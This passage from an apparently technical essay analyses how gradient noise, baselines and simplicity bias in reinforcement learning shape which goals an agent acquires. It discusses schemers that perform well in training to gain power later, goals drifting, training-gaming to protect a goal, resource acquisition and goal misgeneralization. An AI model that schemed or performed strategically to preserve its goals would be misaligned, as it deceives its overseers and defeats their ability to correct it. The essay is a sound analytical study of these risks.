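Regret fell sharply between stages as the LLC rose. Stopping training at the second stage would have produced an agent that sought the corner. If the regrets of the last two policies differed by 0.01, the formula would favour the corner-seeking policy until about 250,000 episodes. If both policies had the same regret, as reward-equivalent policies do, the formula would favour the simpler one however long training lasted.

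This preference does not come from baseline noise, because the posterior involves no step size or noisy gradient steps. Elliott and colleagues also measure each episode's regret against the best return available from its starting state, so under their assumptions every episode of an optimal policy has zero regret. The preference for simplicity still remains. They leave open how the posterior relates to the policies that SGD finds.

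The LLC also differs from the flatness that label noise favours. In the two-parameter network, the LLC is ½ everywhere on the curve of perfect fits, but the trace of the Hessian is 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and 2 at (1, 1). Under the assumptions of Li, Wang and Arora's theorem about gradient noise, the LLC is the same at every perfect fit, so it cannot predict where the noise will move the network.

One observation closer to the conjecture is that the LLC gradually fell in every run during the third stage, while the policy barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as SGD finding simpler representations of the same behaviour. They used REINFORCE without a baseline and did not compare baselines, so the cause could be gradient noise or something else.

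### What reward leaves open

Similar questions arise about the motives of more advanced AI systems. In the behavioural selection model, which *Physics of RL* develops mathematically, a pattern of reasoning gains influence if it leads to well-rewarded actions. Several kinds of motive can lead to such actions. A system might pursue reward itself, or it might be a schemer, performing well in training to gain power later for some other goal. Or it might have a patchwork of narrower motives that together suit the training tasks.

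These motives can produce the same behaviour in training, so reward alone cannot determine which one a system acquires. Supporters of the model say the outcome depends partly on implicit priors, such as habits from pretraining and a tendency toward simple or fast reasoning. A preference caused by baseline noise would be another implicit prior. Baselines can also affect behavioural selection more directly, because a committal baseline may prevent a system from trying an action that would have earned more reward.

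Critics object to claims that training "selects for" a trait when nobody explains how the updates produce it. A game-playing agent will probably never discover a glitch that requires 300 precise moves, however large the reward, because training can only reinforce what the agent does. Evolution selected for reproductive fitness, but people do not generally try to have as many descendants as possible. On this view, showing that a goal would earn the most reward is not enough to show that a system will learn it.

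The conjecture about baselines partly answers this objection. The mathematics of label noise explains, update by update, how some small networks lose unnecessary features, but not yet how a large network would come to pursue one goal rather than another.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes two ways a trait such as simplicity could matter. It could contribute to reward, for instance if a simpler goal leaves more parameters free for the task, or it could be an extra criterion that favours one model over another even when both earn the same reward. Noise-driven selection among reward-equivalent policies would be an extra criterion, but Carlsmith finds the argument that simplicity contributes to reward more compelling.

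Some researchers expect training to produce schemers partly because many different long-term goals would lead to scheming, which gives training more chances to find a simple one. Carlsmith argues that the advantage of a simpler goal is probably tiny. A capable model already has to represent concepts such as honesty and reward, so adopting one as a goal may only require a pointer to it. With 2⁵⁰ concepts, an average pointer would need at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 parameters in a model with a trillion.

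Carlsmith is therefore tempted to think that other influences on training outweigh such differences, though the differences might matter more early on, when a model has fewer useful structures to work with. This argument makes a large effect through simplicity less plausible, but it applies less to flatness, which does not depend on how many parameters the goal needs.

### Which goals noise would favour

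A small extension of the Gaussian policy shows that noise can favour either the intended goal or a proxy. Suppose an agent decides how far to move right, and its mean action is

v₁²c + v₂²w

where c is the strength of a signal from the coin and w is the strength of a signal from the end wall. In every training level, c is 1, w is 2, and the best action is 1. If both parameters start at 0.1 and follow the exact gradient, the wall ends up contributing 93% of the mean action, because its stronger signal makes the agent learn it faster.

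Noise from the baseline then has the opposite effect, favouring policies whose mean action is less sensitive to the parameters. The squared gradient of the mean action is 4 if the agent relies only on the coin and 8 if it relies only on the wall, so the noise gradually shifts the agent toward the coin.

With the same reward, σ and step size as in the earlier Gaussian example, a small-step approximation predicts that the coin will contribute half the mean action after about 18,000 steps with a baseline of 1 and 1.4 million with the value baseline. The worse baseline leads to the intended goal sooner here. But if the coin has the stronger signal, the agent first learns mainly to follow the coin, and noise gradually shifts it toward following the wall. A better baseline would then help preserve the intended goal.

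Simplicity and flatness can favour different policies. Suppose 100 tasks all require an output of 1. One network computes uv once and uses it for every task, while another multiplies a separate pair of parameters for each task. If every parameter is 1, the average squared gradient of the output is 2 in both networks, so label noise would not favour either. However, the first network is simpler, with an LLC of ½ compared with 50 for the second.

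A general motive resembles the shared pair because a system can use it in many tasks. Examples include pursuing reward and intended goals such as following the user's instructions. Elliott and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that acquiring resources might be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for every environment. It could then have a higher probability under their posterior even if it earned somewhat less reward.

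*Physics of RL* compares reward-seeking with task-specific heuristics. In its equations, reward-seeking becomes more common if it starts with a skill advantage or improves quickly, and if learning in one environment transfers to others. Under the essay's assumptions about transfer, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. The equations have no term for gradient noise, so they do not predict how a better baseline would change the result.

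Noise could also make goals drift without favouring any of them. Carlsmith discusses the possibility that a schemer's final goal will "float around", because many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. A less noisy gradient might slow this drift and preserve the schemer's goal. It would also make scheming more worthwhile for a system that performs well in order to protect its goal. More noise could defeat that strategy, but it could also alter a good goal in situations that training does not test, so a less noisy gradient is neither safer nor riskier in general.

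### Data, reward and the starting model

In practice, the effect may be negligible compared with that of the training data. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured what share of training levels needs to distinguish the intended goal from a proxy. They trained PPO agents on three maze tasks and varied this share from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

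With ordinary random sampling, agents learned the intended goal in two of the tasks once about 10% of levels separated it from the proxy. The third task needed about 1%. Methods that train more often on levels where the agent has high regret tend to choose these levels more often, because an agent that follows the proxy does badly on them. With these methods, 1% was enough in the maze where cheese usually lay in the corner. The most capable version, which edited levels and knew the best possible score for each, worked well on all three tasks at every share tested above zero. When it didn't know the best possible scores, it did worse than random sampling on one task.

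The pressure from noise can be roughly compared with the pressure from data by expressing it in units of reward. In the two-parameter Gaussian policy, noise affects selection like a penalty equal to the reward lost to fluctuations in the mean action. With a baseline of 1, this penalty is about 0.034 at (2, 0.5) and 0.016 at (1, 1), so noise favours the flatter policy, (1, 1), by about 0.018 in reward. With the value baseline, the difference is only about 0.0002.

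If following a proxy loses 1 unit of reward on each level that separates the goals, such levels would need to make up 1.8% of training to balance the first preference. About one level in 4,400 would be enough to balance the second. The numbers would differ in a real network, but on these estimates, even a small amount of informative data could outweigh the noise from a reasonably good baseline.

The reward and the starting model can also outweigh a slight preference from noise. Elliott and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to prefer longer answers. A bias that acts only between equally rewarded policies cannot correct this, just as it cannot correct reward hacking. The starting model matters because reinforcement learning tends to stay close to it, as *RL's Razor* found. For a model trained with GRPO on single answers, a more accurate estimate of the group mean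 would usually remove little noise.

However, data and reward can only outweigh noise where they distinguish between the goals. Developers cannot include every future situation in training, so two goals that differ in later situations may earn the same reward throughout training. Even a weak preference could then eventually determine which one is learned. Noise could also determine the outcome early, while two goals are almost evenly matched, as it did among the tied correct outputs in Lochab and colleagues' experiment. Brown and Young found that early preferences can persist through later training, so the effects of an early accident could last.

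This argument supports the importance of chance more strongly than the importance of baselines. The network's random starting parameters and the choice of prompts can also break ties between goals, and a baseline removes neither source of randomness. A poor baseline is most likely to affect which goal is learned if it adds a large share of the total noise and the goals stay tied for much of training.
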